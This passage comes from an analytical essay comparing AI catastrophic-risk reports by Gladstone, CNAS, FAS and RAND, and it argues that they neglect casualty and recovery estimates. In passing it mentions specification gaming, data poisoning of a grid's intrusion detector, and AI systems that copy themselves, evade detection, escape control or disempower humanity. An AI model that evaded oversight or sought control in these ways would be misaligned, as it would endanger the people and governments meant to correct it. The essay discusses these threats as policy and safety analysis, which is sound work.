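A harsher version of the charge is that labs exaggerate what their systems will soon be able to do, and that progress will stall before AI becomes dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, the authors respond in the full document that the labs' own engineers expect no such stall and are in the best position to know. They argue that the engineers' view justifies a narrow intervention that would have little downside if the engineers turned out to be wrong. Another objection is that prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng consider the existential risk very low, to which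 the authors reply that many other mainstream researchers disagree.

The authors also defended their methods in interviews. Edouard Harris wrote that they had gone in "looking for reasons to change our minds" and "found the opposite". Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that they had sought out skeptics as well as worried researchers. They had also held workshops where weapons experts from across the U.S. government tried to find flaws in their analysis.

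This is a reasonable defense of how they chose their sources, but the evidence is still thin. Mowshowitz, who largely shares their alarm, counted three quoted lab employees on whether labs could contain their own systems. A skeptic could fairly assume these were the three most worried people out of 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their lab was unprepared. He also thought that setting LeCun and Ng against other researchers amounted to "dueling arguments from authority". The engineers' expectations are better evidence about capabilities than about harm, since someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of how many people a cyberattack on the power grid would kill.

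### A comparison with weapons of mass destruction

The Gladstone report conveys the scale of the danger mainly by comparing it to that of weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It describes AI as creating catastrophic risks that are "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling". The first term presumably covers AI systems whose own effects would be comparable to such a weapon's, and the second covers systems that help someone build or use one. The report also refers to "WMD-scale fatal accidents" and compares the effect of advanced AI on global security to the arrival of nuclear weapons.

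An official can use the comparison to see which department should be concerned, but it is of very little use for planning. Weapons of mass destruction include chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones, and their effects differ enormously. Even among the nuclear attacks the Office of Technology Assessment studied, the highest death toll was 800 times the lowest. An AI disaster with a death toll anywhere in that range, or well below it, would count as "WMD-scale".

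Harris and colleagues' definition of catastrophic risk has the same gap. In a footnote, they define it as the risk of catastrophic events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". This definition is circular and sets an upper limit but no lower one. Without a lower limit like those other researchers have set, nobody can say whether a particular attack or accident would count, so Mowshowitz had to look elsewhere for one.

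Egan quotes a more concrete example from a companion document, in which the company imagines a user typing an order to "crash the North American electric grid" and getting a response good enough to be "catastrophically effective". The same document covers drone swarms, disinformation on a massive scale, psychological manipulation and weaponized biology. The grid example comes closest to a scenario from which an analyst could estimate casualties, but the quoted passages end when the attack succeeds and don't specify how much of the grid fails or for how long.

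Neither the report's summary nor the accounts by reviewers who had the full document contain an estimate of deaths, a description of how survivors would live or a recovery time. The summary does cite the "irreversibility" of the risks as a reason for a wide margin of safety. The word is easy to justify for a stolen or published model, because nobody can retrieve every copy, but the summary gives no argument that the world couldn't recover from the damage. Jeremie Harris did mention one long-term effect to TIME. He said the worst cases included a catastrophe that shut down AI research for everybody, so that people never got its benefits.

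### What the breakout timeline measures

The most precise quantity in the summary is the *AI breakout timeline*, the time an actor would need to train an AI system from scratch that equals the current state of the art. The term resembles "breakout time" in nuclear diplomacy, which is how long a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. The report's example is a set of regulations designed to keep the timeline at 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a system equivalent to GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023.

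The summary contains no formula, but the simplest version would be

T = C / R

where C is the amount of computation needed to train the system and R is the amount the actor can perform each month. One estimate that Mowshowitz cites puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. To hold an actor to 18 months, a regulator would have to keep R below about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations a month.

Many of the Gladstone report's proposals act on one of these two variables. Export controls on chips and rules for cloud providers lower R. Better algorithms lower C, and if they halved it, the same actor would need only nine months. According to TIME, the report suggests that a new federal agency could explore blocking publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but concedes that this might harm the American industry and prove unworkable. It also acknowledges that controlling AI through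 computing power might eventually become impractical.

Theft and open release also undermine the measure, because its definition refers to training from scratch, and an actor who copies the weights doesn't have to wait. The Gladstone report describes theft as likely to succeed, so an 18-month timeline would be much less reassuring than it sounds unless the labs also improved their security.

The 18-month timeline ends with a copy of GPT-4. When the authors finished their plan, the public had been using that model for almost a year without a catastrophe. The timeline measures how far behind a rival is, as a stand-in for how soon a dangerous capability might spread. It could be 18 months whether the eventual attack killed a thousand people or a billion. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, began its calculations with the attack itself.

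The licensing system in the full document also relies on computation. Mowshowitz reports four tiers, with thresholds at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. The report describes systems in the top tier as too dangerous to develop at the time because people might lose control of them. On the estimate above, that tier already included GPT-4. The report also describes a leak of weights from the third tier as an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk. Mowshowitz doubted this because GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, would fall in that tier, and he didn't think publishing its weights would be a big deal. He suggested 10²⁷ as the lowest realistic threshold for a ban. An estimate of the harm someone could do with a third-tier model would have helped to settle the disagreement, but both sides argued from the size of the training run.

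In a reply beneath the review, the Gladstone team said that all the numerical thresholds were examples and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat the thresholds as proposals anyway. Much of the public discussion did concern the limits on computing power. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a set size.

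### Contingency plans for the government to write

The second of the action plan's five "lines of effort" deals with preparedness and response. Harris and colleagues recommend that the government set up working groups across its agencies, train officials, develop a framework of "indications and warnings" for AI incidents, and coordinate "the development of scenario-based contingency plans". Officials would use the warning indicators to recognize that an incident was approaching or under way, and the contingency plans to respond to it. The plans could in principle cover food, medical care and public order.

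The summary contains no such plan and no list of indicators. VentureBeat likewise describes the contingency plan as something the government should have. Mowshowitz's account of the full section mentions lists of officials and organizations to involve and of topics to teach them, but no drafted plan. He sums up the section's purpose as getting the government's people prepared and informed. The authors were willing to draft other things in detail. AI Industry Foundation's *The Gladstone AI Reports*, an announcement for a class on the project, notes that a footnote led to a complete draft AI bill.

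The emergency measures Mowshowitz describes are all directed at the companies. The government could suspend a developer's license, order it to disable certain capabilities or impose a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. These powers might stop an incident from growing, but they would not help a city that had already lost electricity. They might also be of little use against a system that had escaped its developer's control, a problem other researchers addressed in emergency planning work in 2025 and 2026.

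The missing plans also weaken the breakout timeline. Harris and colleagues expect regulators to set their own thresholds according to "the lead times required by contingency planners". That is sensible, because the usefulness of a warning depends on what people can do with it. Planners who had to stockpile food or spare transformers would need far more warning than the hour or so that was sufficient at Teton, and without an estimate of the damage they cannot tell a regulator whether 18 months is enough.

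## Primers for policymakers from CNAS and FAS (2024 to 2026)

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the primer *Catalyzing Crisis* in 2024. In it, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers rank crises by how well governments can cope with them, so their lower limit for a catastrophe doesn't depend on the number of deaths. The Gladstone report, published less than four months earlier, had defined catastrophic risk without a lower limit. Drexel and Withers wrote for national security officials, who they thought were hearing a great deal about biased algorithms and human extinction but too little about the dangers in between.

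### Ranking crises by whether states can cope

| Event | What it demands of governments |
|---|---|
| Emergency | A local response |
| Disaster | A regional response |
| Catastrophe | The highest levels of state response, to effects that governments at first cannot manage or manage badly, with large losses of life or economic vitality |
| Existential event | More than all states can provide, ending in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization |

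This scale of consequences has an advantage over a fixed number of deaths. A flood that a rich country handles within a week could overwhelm a poor one, and officials need to know whether their own response would be adequate. The scale also accounts for incompetence, since a government that mismanages an outbreak can turn a disaster into a catastrophe.

But the CNAS scale is hard to apply without the figures it seems not to require. Judging whether a state could cope means comparing what the survivors would need with what the state has. The single-city attack in the Office of Technology Assessment's study would clearly count as a catastrophe on the CNAS scale, but showing this required an estimate of the number of injured.

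There is also a gap near the top of the scale. A severe nuclear winter might overwhelm every government for several years and still leave enough people to rebuild. Like an existential event, it would exceed what states could manage, but it would not be irreversible. Classifying it would require an estimate of recovery.

CNAS gives three main examples of possible AI catastrophes: faster production of biological weapons, financial meltdowns caused by AI trading, and accidental exchanges of weapons when command systems that use AI fail. The executive summary and introduction give no death toll or monetary cost for any of them. The three would need very different responses, since a nuclear exchange could destroy hospitals and power stations that a financial crash would leave standing. For the nuclear example, CNAS could easily have started with the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates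 of deaths, published 45 years earlier.

### Four dimensions of AI safety

CNAS says it goes no further because the full range of likely AI catastrophes and their impacts is difficult to predict, particularly since the dangers will depend on how people integrate AI into fields where a failure could disrupt society. Drexel and Withers instead sort earlier research into four "dimensions" of AI safety. If an electric grid run partly by AI software went down, each dimension would help explain the failure.

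- **New capabilities** are the things AI systems have become able to do, including abilities that emerge unexpectedly or that nobody has yet noticed. The software might turn out to be able to find flaws in the grid's controls.
- **Technical safety challenges** are failures of the software itself. In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies the letter of its instructions and defeats their purpose, for instance by cutting off a city to keep the voltage stable everywhere else. Other systems are confident when they are wrong, or an attacker fools them with doctored data.
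- **Integration into complex systems** covers the people and machinery around the software. Operators may trust it too much and lose the skill to work without it. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.
- **Conditions of AI development** concern why the software was unsafe in the first place. Competition between companies or countries may have rushed it, or its developer may have spent too little on safety research.

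An analyst who worked through all four could explain in detail why a blackout happened, but would not know how long it lasted or how many people died. Some of the issues do affect the aftermath. Operators who have lost their skills would take longer to restart the grid by hand, and tight coupling helps determine how far the blackout spreads. CNAS also lists "social resilience", but as one of the conditions of development, and it considers how those conditions affect the safety of AI tools.

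The difficulty of prediction is a good reason not to forecast which catastrophe will happen, especially since CNAS says these problems are most likely to cause one in combination. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the consequences. The Office of Technology Assessment couldn't predict a nuclear war, so it assumed one. Drexel and Withers could likewise have assumed a level of integration, such as a grid in which AI software controls a third of the power stations. Their document is a primer, though, and officials new to the subject need its vocabulary before they need casualty tables.

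In its summary, CNAS cites past incidents involving finance, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and nuclear command and control as hints of what AI might set off. The summary doesn't give death tolls for these incidents or describe how the affected places recovered, although past incidents are among the few cases where researchers can look up both.

CNAS does point out that AI tools can weaken a government's ability to cope once a catastrophe begins, by degrading the information the public receives. On a scale based on ability to cope, this could turn a disaster into a catastrophe without any more physical damage. If residents below the Teton Dam had been used to convincing fake calls, more of them might have ignored the sheriffs' warnings and drowned. The summary does not estimate the size of this effect.

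### From national resilience to incident response

CNAS recommends that the U.S. government plan for AI catastrophes abroad that might affect the United States, and reduce the risk by "bolstering American resilience". The recommendation follows from the primer's most contentious claim, that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to originate in China. Drexel and Withers attach no probability to this claim but give three reasons for it: the Communist Party is trying to accelerate AI development, has a record of mismanaging crises, and censors information about accidents.

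The summary doesn't specify what resilience would involve. An engineered disease arriving from abroad would call for vaccines and hospital beds, while a foreign financial crash might call for emergency lending to banks. A government could spend heavily on one and remain unprepared for the other. CNAS itself emphasized prevention. Its announcement of a panel that July, *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*, describes the primer as proposing "actionable solutions to avoid the worst outcomes".

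CNAS returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, which describes what the federal government would need to manage AI risks. (Janet Egan, the lead author, is a former Australian official, not the CNN reporter who covered the Gladstone report.) The Trump administration had already published its AI Action Plan, which favored rapid innovation, and the paper looks for ways to prepare that would not require heavy regulation. It recommends that the government build "situational awareness" of what AI systems can do, the agility to change policy quickly, and the ability to respond to incidents.

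The advice on incidents is much more concrete than the earlier call for resilience. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to help update the response playbooks of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect computer networks and essential services. They recommend regular tabletop exercises for officials, companies and non-profits, and a formal review of the lessons for responders after each incident. They also want the US government to discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

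Egan and colleagues list contingency planning for AI risk scenarios under policy agility, and its stated purpose is to "allow expedited policy action". Such a plan might give officials a draft rule to issue within days of a new threat, but it would not necessarily cover how a governor should feed a city. It may therefore not be the planning that Harris and colleagues had left to the government, although it sounds similar.

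The 2024 CNAS primer is about a national catastrophe, possibly of foreign origin, but is vague about how to prepare for one. The 2025 CNAS report describes preparations well, but for an incident that responders might still contain. Its recommendations mention no agency responsible for health care or disaster relief. This omission makes sense for a cyberattack that engineers can stop within hours, but much less for an attack with biological weapons, which Egan and colleagues also name as a danger.

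They also worry that a catastrophic incident could provoke a public backlash and hold back American AI, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, in their account, derailed nuclear energy for decades. This long-term consequence may persuade an administration that cares about innovation. But the comparison leaves out that the two accidents did very different amounts of harm to the people living nearby.

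### A chapter on consequences

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has an older connection to the subject. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded it in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) came out of a series of workshops with more than 300 participants, which it ran with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies that also funded the work. The report appeared in May 2026 and has a full chapter on consequences. Its working model of risk is

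risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat covers who might cause harm and with what capabilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the resulting harm. FAS assigns no numbers to the three terms, so nobody can compute the product. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by damage would apply here too. The formula is still useful as an argument for resilience, because halving the consequence reduces the risk by as much as halving the threat. Even that holds only if the terms are independent. FAS argues that AI can affect all three at once, and that poor oversight, a vulnerability, could turn an AI system into a threat.

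The chapter classifies harm by magnitude, temporal profile and systemic depth. *Magnitude* runs from local disruption to large-scale loss of life, and *temporal profile* describes whether effects pass quickly or persist. *Systemic depth* is how far the harm reaches into politics, the economy and society, including how durable it is and how easily people can remedy it. This comes close to a measure of recovery. An analyst could use it to ask how many years a country would need to restore its power supply or its elections, but FAS gives no units or worked example.

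About four of the chapter's eleven pages deal with strategic stability, meaning the conditions that keep rival powers from starting a war or escalating one. The danger described is that an AI system gives a false or ambiguous warning, officials have little time to check it, and the other side misreads their reaction. FAS cites the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false alarm from a satellite system in 1983. A war that began this way would be a consequence of AI failure, but these pages explain only how it would start.

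### Worst cases without casualty estimates

FAS then presents a set of worst-case scenarios, which it uses as stress tests without judging their plausibility. This is close to conditional analysis. In the biological scenario, AI helps someone design and spread a pathogen faster than health agencies can detect it. FAS expects the harm to be large, deep and long-lasting, and to extend from public health to the economy and international relations. It doesn't estimate how many people would fall ill or die.

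The radiological scenario is more specific about the kind of harm. A "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, might cause few immediate casualties but widespread panic and long-term economic disruption. In the cyber scenario, a power failure spreads to communications, the economy and the armed forces. The scenario describes which systems would fail, but not what people would do without water or medicine, or how engineers would restore power.

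The chapter gives loss figures only in its discussion of loss of control. FAS compares a rogue AI system to NotPetya, malware that did more than $10 billion of damage, and COVID-19, which cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. Both copied themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. FAS adds that neither was a superintelligent adversary, and that a rogue AI might do vastly more harm.

NotPetya's damage was about a thousandth of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe mentioned earlier, and COVID-19's exceeded that threshold. These two reference points do little to narrow the range for AI, because they are a thousand times apart and the true figure may be higher than both. Both also measure damage in dollars, and the chapter gives no death toll for COVID-19. It also doesn't use the pandemic to show how hospitals coped or how quickly economies recovered, although governments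 have extensive records of both.

The scenarios are a better starting point for consequence analysis than the analogies. FAS judges that AI is currently making familiar kinds of attack easier and faster rather than creating entirely new categories of harm. If that is right, analysts can borrow damage estimates from people who already study epidemics and blackouts. Loss of control is the main exception, because the cause of the damage might still be active afterward.

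FAS notes that civilians are often particularly vulnerable and could suffer death, displacement and economic loss, but it doesn't identify which civilians. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, described the likely survivors of the largest attack it considered.

The recommendations cover response more fully. One of FAS's five "pillars" is resilience "for when prevention fails", and in its summary FAS recommends stronger cyber defenses, public health plans and crisis communication. It also proposes a reserve corps of AI specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency, and methods for converting AI test results into estimates of real-world risk.

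FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, an eight-page briefing booklet written before the full report, condenses the same framework. It defines consequence as what happens when failures occur, including the scale, duration and systemic impact of the harm. The same sentence then returns to AI as an "accelerant" that makes harmful acts easier, which is a point about causes.

The booklet's sixth recommendation is to invest in resilience and "consequence management". FAS assumes that even well-governed systems will fail, and that "the question is how much those failures matter." It recommends incident reporting, crisis response, redundancy and coordination between fields. But the booklet doesn't estimate, for example, how long a hospital's backup generators would have to run.

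## RAND's 2024 assessment of AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

Before 2022, U.S. agencies dealt with the largest dangers separately. According to Breaking Defense, nobody had made a coordinated, government-wide assessment of them or a plan for responding if one occurred. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires both. It lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies".

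The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked RAND for the assessment. Willis and colleagues interpreted "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology. Their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* has separate chapters on nuclear war and AI, written for the same sponsor, under the same law and with the same questions. This makes it the closest any study comes to a controlled comparison of how analysts treat the two dangers.

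### What the Act requires

The Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA two main jobs, one of which is the assessment. The U.S. Code calls for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It also calls for separate estimates of each danger's likelihood and potential consequences "where reasonably feasible and credible", an exception that turned out to matter a good deal for AI.

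The Secretary must also plan for the survivors, by adding an annex to each of the plans that coordinate federal agencies in a disaster. Each annex must include a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, which the U.S. Code lists as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The strategy must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise can't help much.

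Congress therefore required a conditional analysis by law. None of these assumptions specifies what caused the disaster, so officials could write most of the annex without deciding whether missiles, hackers or an AI system had brought down the power grid.

FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so the exercise has no due date until the annex is added.

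### Four kinds of harm

Willis and colleagues divided the work among specialists. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon covered nuclear war, and Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covered AI. Some differences between the chapters may therefore come from their authors. All of them were supposed to describe the pathways to a catastrophe and then its consequences in four categories:

- **Mortality** is the rough number of deaths within a few years, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
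- **Ecosystem instability** is damage to the natural systems people depend on.
- **Societal instability** is disruption of the economy and government.
- **Reduced human capability** is the loss of things such as bodily health, ties to other people and control over one's surroundings. The idea comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

The last three have scales for intensity, geographic extent and duration, which runs from months to centuries. Willis and colleagues included them so that an event that killed relatively few people but brought civil society to a halt would count as a catastrophe. This suits AI well, since a failure of payment systems or power supplies might do most of its harm by halting civil society.

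Willis and colleagues gave less weight to probabilities than the Act might suggest, both because evidence was scarce and because they thought comparing six very different dangers by their odds would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to describe how each danger could unfold and what it would do, an approach known as "storyline" analysis.

RAND's assessment gives high confidence ratings on recovery only in the two obvious cases, that humanity can recover from events short of a catastrophe and cannot recover from extinction. It gives medium confidence about how people recover from a catastrophe, because history offers some examples, and low confidence about recovery from a collapse of civilization.

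RAND's 2024 assessment is based mainly on published, unclassified research, so each chapter reflects what others had already studied. Decades of Cold War damage models were available for the nuclear chapter, but nothing similar was available for the AI chapter.

### The nuclear and AI chapters compared

| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Hundreds of millions directly, possibly billions indirectly | No estimate |
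| Economic loss | Hundreds of trillions of dollars | No estimate |
| Government and society | Destruction of government infrastructure, possibly total collapse of governments | Possible destabilization of social, economic and governance systems |
| Environment | Severe damage, with some effects lasting millennia | Possible worsening of damage people already do |
| Timing | Hours of fighting, weeks of direct deaths, years of indirect deaths | Risk grows over the next decade; no timetable for the harm |
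| Likelihood | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80 percent | "Deeply uncertain" |
| Evidence | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

The two chapters differ least in the likelihood row. A range from negligible to above 80 percent gives a planner almost no guidance, but Geist and Moon still describe what a nuclear war would do.

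RAND's researchers cite a 1960s calculation by the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven, who found that a 400-megaton strike would kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of the country's industry. They also cite a calculation on nuclear winter, which found that if fifty 15-kiloton weapons hit each city in the world with at least 10 million inhabitants, the fires would put less than 165 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, even on worst-case assumptions. The asteroid impact associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs put up between 750 million and 2.5 billion tons. Partly for this reason, they judged that nuclear winter was unlikely to cause human extinction.

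The nuclear chapter is less complete on the later stages and gives no estimate of recovery time. The authors think attacks designed to prevent economic recovery would probably succeed, which is a bleaker conclusion than those drawn from most of the Cold War models. They mention predictions that survivors would return to preindustrial life or to "total barbarism", but consider such effects hard to predict and perhaps only loosely related to the number of weapons.

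In the first half of the AI chapter, Kalra and Lathrop describe five mechanisms by which AI could contribute to a disaster. It could give dangerous information to malicious people, pursue badly specified goals, fail in unfamiliar conditions, be deliberately manipulated, or make errors that are hard to detect and correct. They then apply these mechanisms to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, disruption of social and economic systems, and the disempowerment of humanity.

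Kalra and Lathrop give a good reason for organizing the chapter this way. An asteroid or a bomb does physical damage, while AI has no inherent physical effect and works "like pouring gas on a fire" that something else started. A nuclear war started by an AI system's false warning would kill as many people as the same war started by a human analyst's mistake. They refer readers to the nuclear chapter for the consequences of such a war.

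This works for nuclear war because the nuclear chapter has numbers. But RAND writes that AI could make a catastrophe worse as well as more likely. It does not estimate by how much, and a nuclear damage model from the 1960s would not include the additional deaths.

In 2024, Kalra and Lathrop found inadequate evidence that AI would add enough to existing dangers to cause a global catastrophe in the period they considered. They described AI systems at the time as limited to a single kind of task, such as classifying images. That description is now badly out of date, but better systems do not resolve the shortage of evidence about consequences.

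### Blackouts and disempowerment

The discussion of infrastructure comes closest to a scenario from which an analyst could estimate casualties. Operators could use AI to forecast electricity demand, assess the stability of the grid and detect intruders. An attacker could corrupt the data used to train the detection system, so that it missed a later attack. Or the attacker might send fake discount offers that persuade customers to use electricity at peak times. The resulting overload could cause widespread outages and affect essential services such as hospitals. Kalra and Lathrop do not say how many hospitals would be affected or for how long.

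The only figure in this part of the chapter is the $440 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new high-speed trading software. The loss was a disaster for the firm, but a planner can learn very little from it about a financial crisis that spreads through a whole economy.

According to RAND's assessment, whether such disruptions become a global catastrophe depends on how weak and interconnected the affected systems are, not on revolutionary AI abilities. If that is right, the damage depends largely on things engineers can find out today, such as how long a water treatment plant can run without outside power.

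Willis and colleagues illustrate their method with a severe solar storm that damages the electric grid and causes a long blackout. To prepare, they suggest stockpiling high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, and building small local grids that can run independently. They also propose food stocks and well-funded relief operations to keep people fed until the power returns. Repairs after a cyberattack could be quite different, since the transformers might be intact, but people would still need food.

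The analysis of human disempowerment stops at an earlier stage. Kalra and Lathrop describe much the same fear of a power-seeking AI system as the Gladstone report, but they consider its likelihood over a century unknowable and see no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years. They also find it unclear how a loss of control would lead to catastrophe. They ask what the system would have to do and what the real-world consequences would be, but answer neither question. They call such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

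The assessment's own framework offers a way to start describing what happens after an AI takeover, though it is reasonable to complain that people who warn about takeover are vague on this. Its definition of reduced human capability includes losing control over one's surroundings, which is close to what disempowerment means. Kalra and Lathrop quote the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who joked in 1970 that computers might keep people as pets. Nobody would have to die in that outcome, but the damage would still be severe, worldwide and perhaps permanent. Kalra and Lathrop could have placed it on the framework's scales without a death toll or a probability.

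### Why response and recovery are "not applicable"

For each danger, Willis and colleagues sorted possible countermeasures into four groups, according to whether they prevent the event, interrupt the process that leads to harm, reduce the severity of the effects, or improve response and recovery. The entries for three of the dangers show how unusual AI is:

| | Nuclear war | AI | Supervolcanoes |
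|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the event | Reduce tensions and arsenals | Develop safe systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | No credible options |
| Interrupt the process | Destroy or intercept weapons | Oversee and monitor systems; keep the ability to roll them back | No credible options |
| Reduce severity | Shelters, evacuation, dispersal | *Blank* | Warnings, large-scale evacuation, untested geoengineering |
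| Improve response and recovery | Stockpile food and medicine; keep government running | "Not applicable" | Disaster recovery, evacuation, replacement resources |

Willis and colleagues offer several ways to prevent or interrupt an AI catastrophe but none to deal with its effects. The table cell for reducing severity is empty in both the AI chapter and the summary of the whole assessment, and the discussion of countermeasures doesn't explain why. By contrast, the useful measures for supervolcanoes all concern the effects of an eruption, because nobody knows how to stop one.

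RAND explains the "not applicable" by saying that the many undefined pathways to an AI catastrophe make it "impractical, if not infeasible" to review how society might recover. This reasoning has some merit, since survivors' needs differ from one catastrophe to another, and after a complete loss of control there might be no government left to meet them. A generic recovery plan could also give officials false confidence.

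Still, the reason supports a much narrower conclusion. Kalra and Lathrop name several pathways, and two of them lead to nuclear war and pandemics, for which their colleagues list response measures. If food stockpiles are worth having after a nuclear war, they are worth having after one that began with an AI error. The pathway also matters least during recovery, because people without clean water need roughly the same things whatever contaminated it. The Act's annex is based on the same principle.

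The closest thing to a response measure for AI is the advice to keep the ability to modify a system or roll it back if something goes wrong. Like the emergency powers in the Gladstone report, this would not help people already harmed. Kalra and Lathrop also warn that a system might copy itself and evade detection.

Among their general recommendations, Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans when adequate evidence supports the assessment of a risk, but also to adapt plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. An official who followed only the first recommendation could put off planning for AI indefinitely, because the evidence about AI is among the weakest in the assessment. The second seems better suited to risks with such weak evidence.

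### What pandemics get

Nuclear war is an unusually demanding comparison because governments have built and tested the weapons and studied their effects since the 1940s. Pandemics are a fairer comparison, at least in part. Willis and colleagues report strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for assessing the risk of laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered diseases.

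The summary entry for pandemics lists illness and death as the primary consequence and economic and social disruption "on a massive scale" as a secondary one, but gives no death toll. The summary gives a death toll for only one of the six dangers, nuclear war, so AI is not unusual in lacking one.

But pandemics have entries for both severity and recovery. Willis and colleagues recommend preparedness measures, stronger public confidence in the institutions responsible for them, faster development of medical countermeasures such as vaccines, and better official communication. They list these measures for severe pandemics in general, including engineered ones, about which they have little evidence.

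One of Kalra and Lathrop's own examples weakens the argument from uncertainty. In it, an AI system helps someone design a molecule with pandemic potential. They point out that the person would still have to make it in the real world, which is a substantial barrier. If the person succeeded, the result would be a pandemic and the measures in the pandemic column would apply, but the AI column has no entry for them.

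The contrast is even sharper with asteroids, since one large enough to devastate a country, about 300 meters across, strikes only about once every 100,000 years. The asteroid chapter includes estimates of deaths for objects of different sizes and shows which critical infrastructure a fairly small asteroid would directly affect if it hit a medium-sized American city. An analyst could do the same for an AI-assisted attack on that city's power supply. Orbital mechanics makes asteroids much easier to predict than people, but analysts don't need it to list the city's hospitals and power stations.

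### What the government has done since

The assessment came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, treated it as the assessment Congress ordered from Homeland Security. Willis and colleagues note that their results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion or policy.

FEMA had already rehearsed for one of the six dangers, an asteroid impact. In April 2024 it and NASA held a tabletop exercise about an asteroid that might hit the earth in 14 years. According to NASA's *TTX5 quicklook report*, participants started with a 45 percent chance that the asteroid would affect nobody, a 28 percent chance that it would affect more than 100,000 people and an 8 percent chance that it would affect more than a million. They had to decide what to do before anyone could narrow that range. They also found that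 no defined plans existed for managing the disaster after an impact, so a good estimate of the damage does not guarantee a plan for dealing with it.

FEMA's large national exercises, held every two years, have dealt with more familiar events. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024), FEMA based the 2024 exercise on a hurricane in Hawaii, complicated by cyberattacks in Guam. Legis1 describes a later exercise about a major cyber incident, which might cover some of the same problems as an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure. The public can't check whether it does because the government does not release the results.

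As of October 2026, there is no known published annex under the Act, exercise to test one, or plan for AI. Officials may have done some of this work without publishing it. The legal duty remains in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, an unofficial copy of the law updated in September 2026.

In January 2025 President Trump set up a council to review the operations, staffing and emergency role of FEMA, the agency that would lead the exercise. At about the same time, he dismissed every member of the council that Congress had created to advise FEMA's head. The review council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The upheaval may have delayed work on the annex, but the Act set no deadline for it.

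## RAND's 2025 study of whether AI could kill everyone

RAND's 2024 assessment did not estimate how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. About six months later, in May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which did count deaths, but only to determine whether anyone would survive. Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, two of the three researchers who wrote it, had also worked on the earlier assessment. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the new project.

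### A hypothesis to disprove

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) says the RAND team began as skeptics. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would prove them wrong. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI system to kill them all with any tool it might have.

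This is a sensible design for people who doubt a danger, because it makes them look for evidence against their own view. One scenario can refute the hypothesis, but a few failed scenarios can't confirm it, because the next one might succeed. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a researcher could concede that a scenario was plausible and still keep the hypothesis.

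Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. Vermeer's team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy, so they set aside whether an AI system would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed if it did. They also excluded lesser outcomes, such as a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

RAND's researchers examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as ways AI might kill everyone, choosing them because people commonly regard them as existential threats. For climate change, they considered malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately heating the planet. Vermeer describes three people analyzing scenarios, with no players taking turns, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the work wargames.

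The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND had given no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to these three routes. A reader replied in the comments that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic should name another one. It seems unfair to ask critics to list what a more intelligent system might invent, but an analyst can't estimate how many people would survive an unspecified attack. Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios leaves the same problem unsolved.

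### Counting who is left

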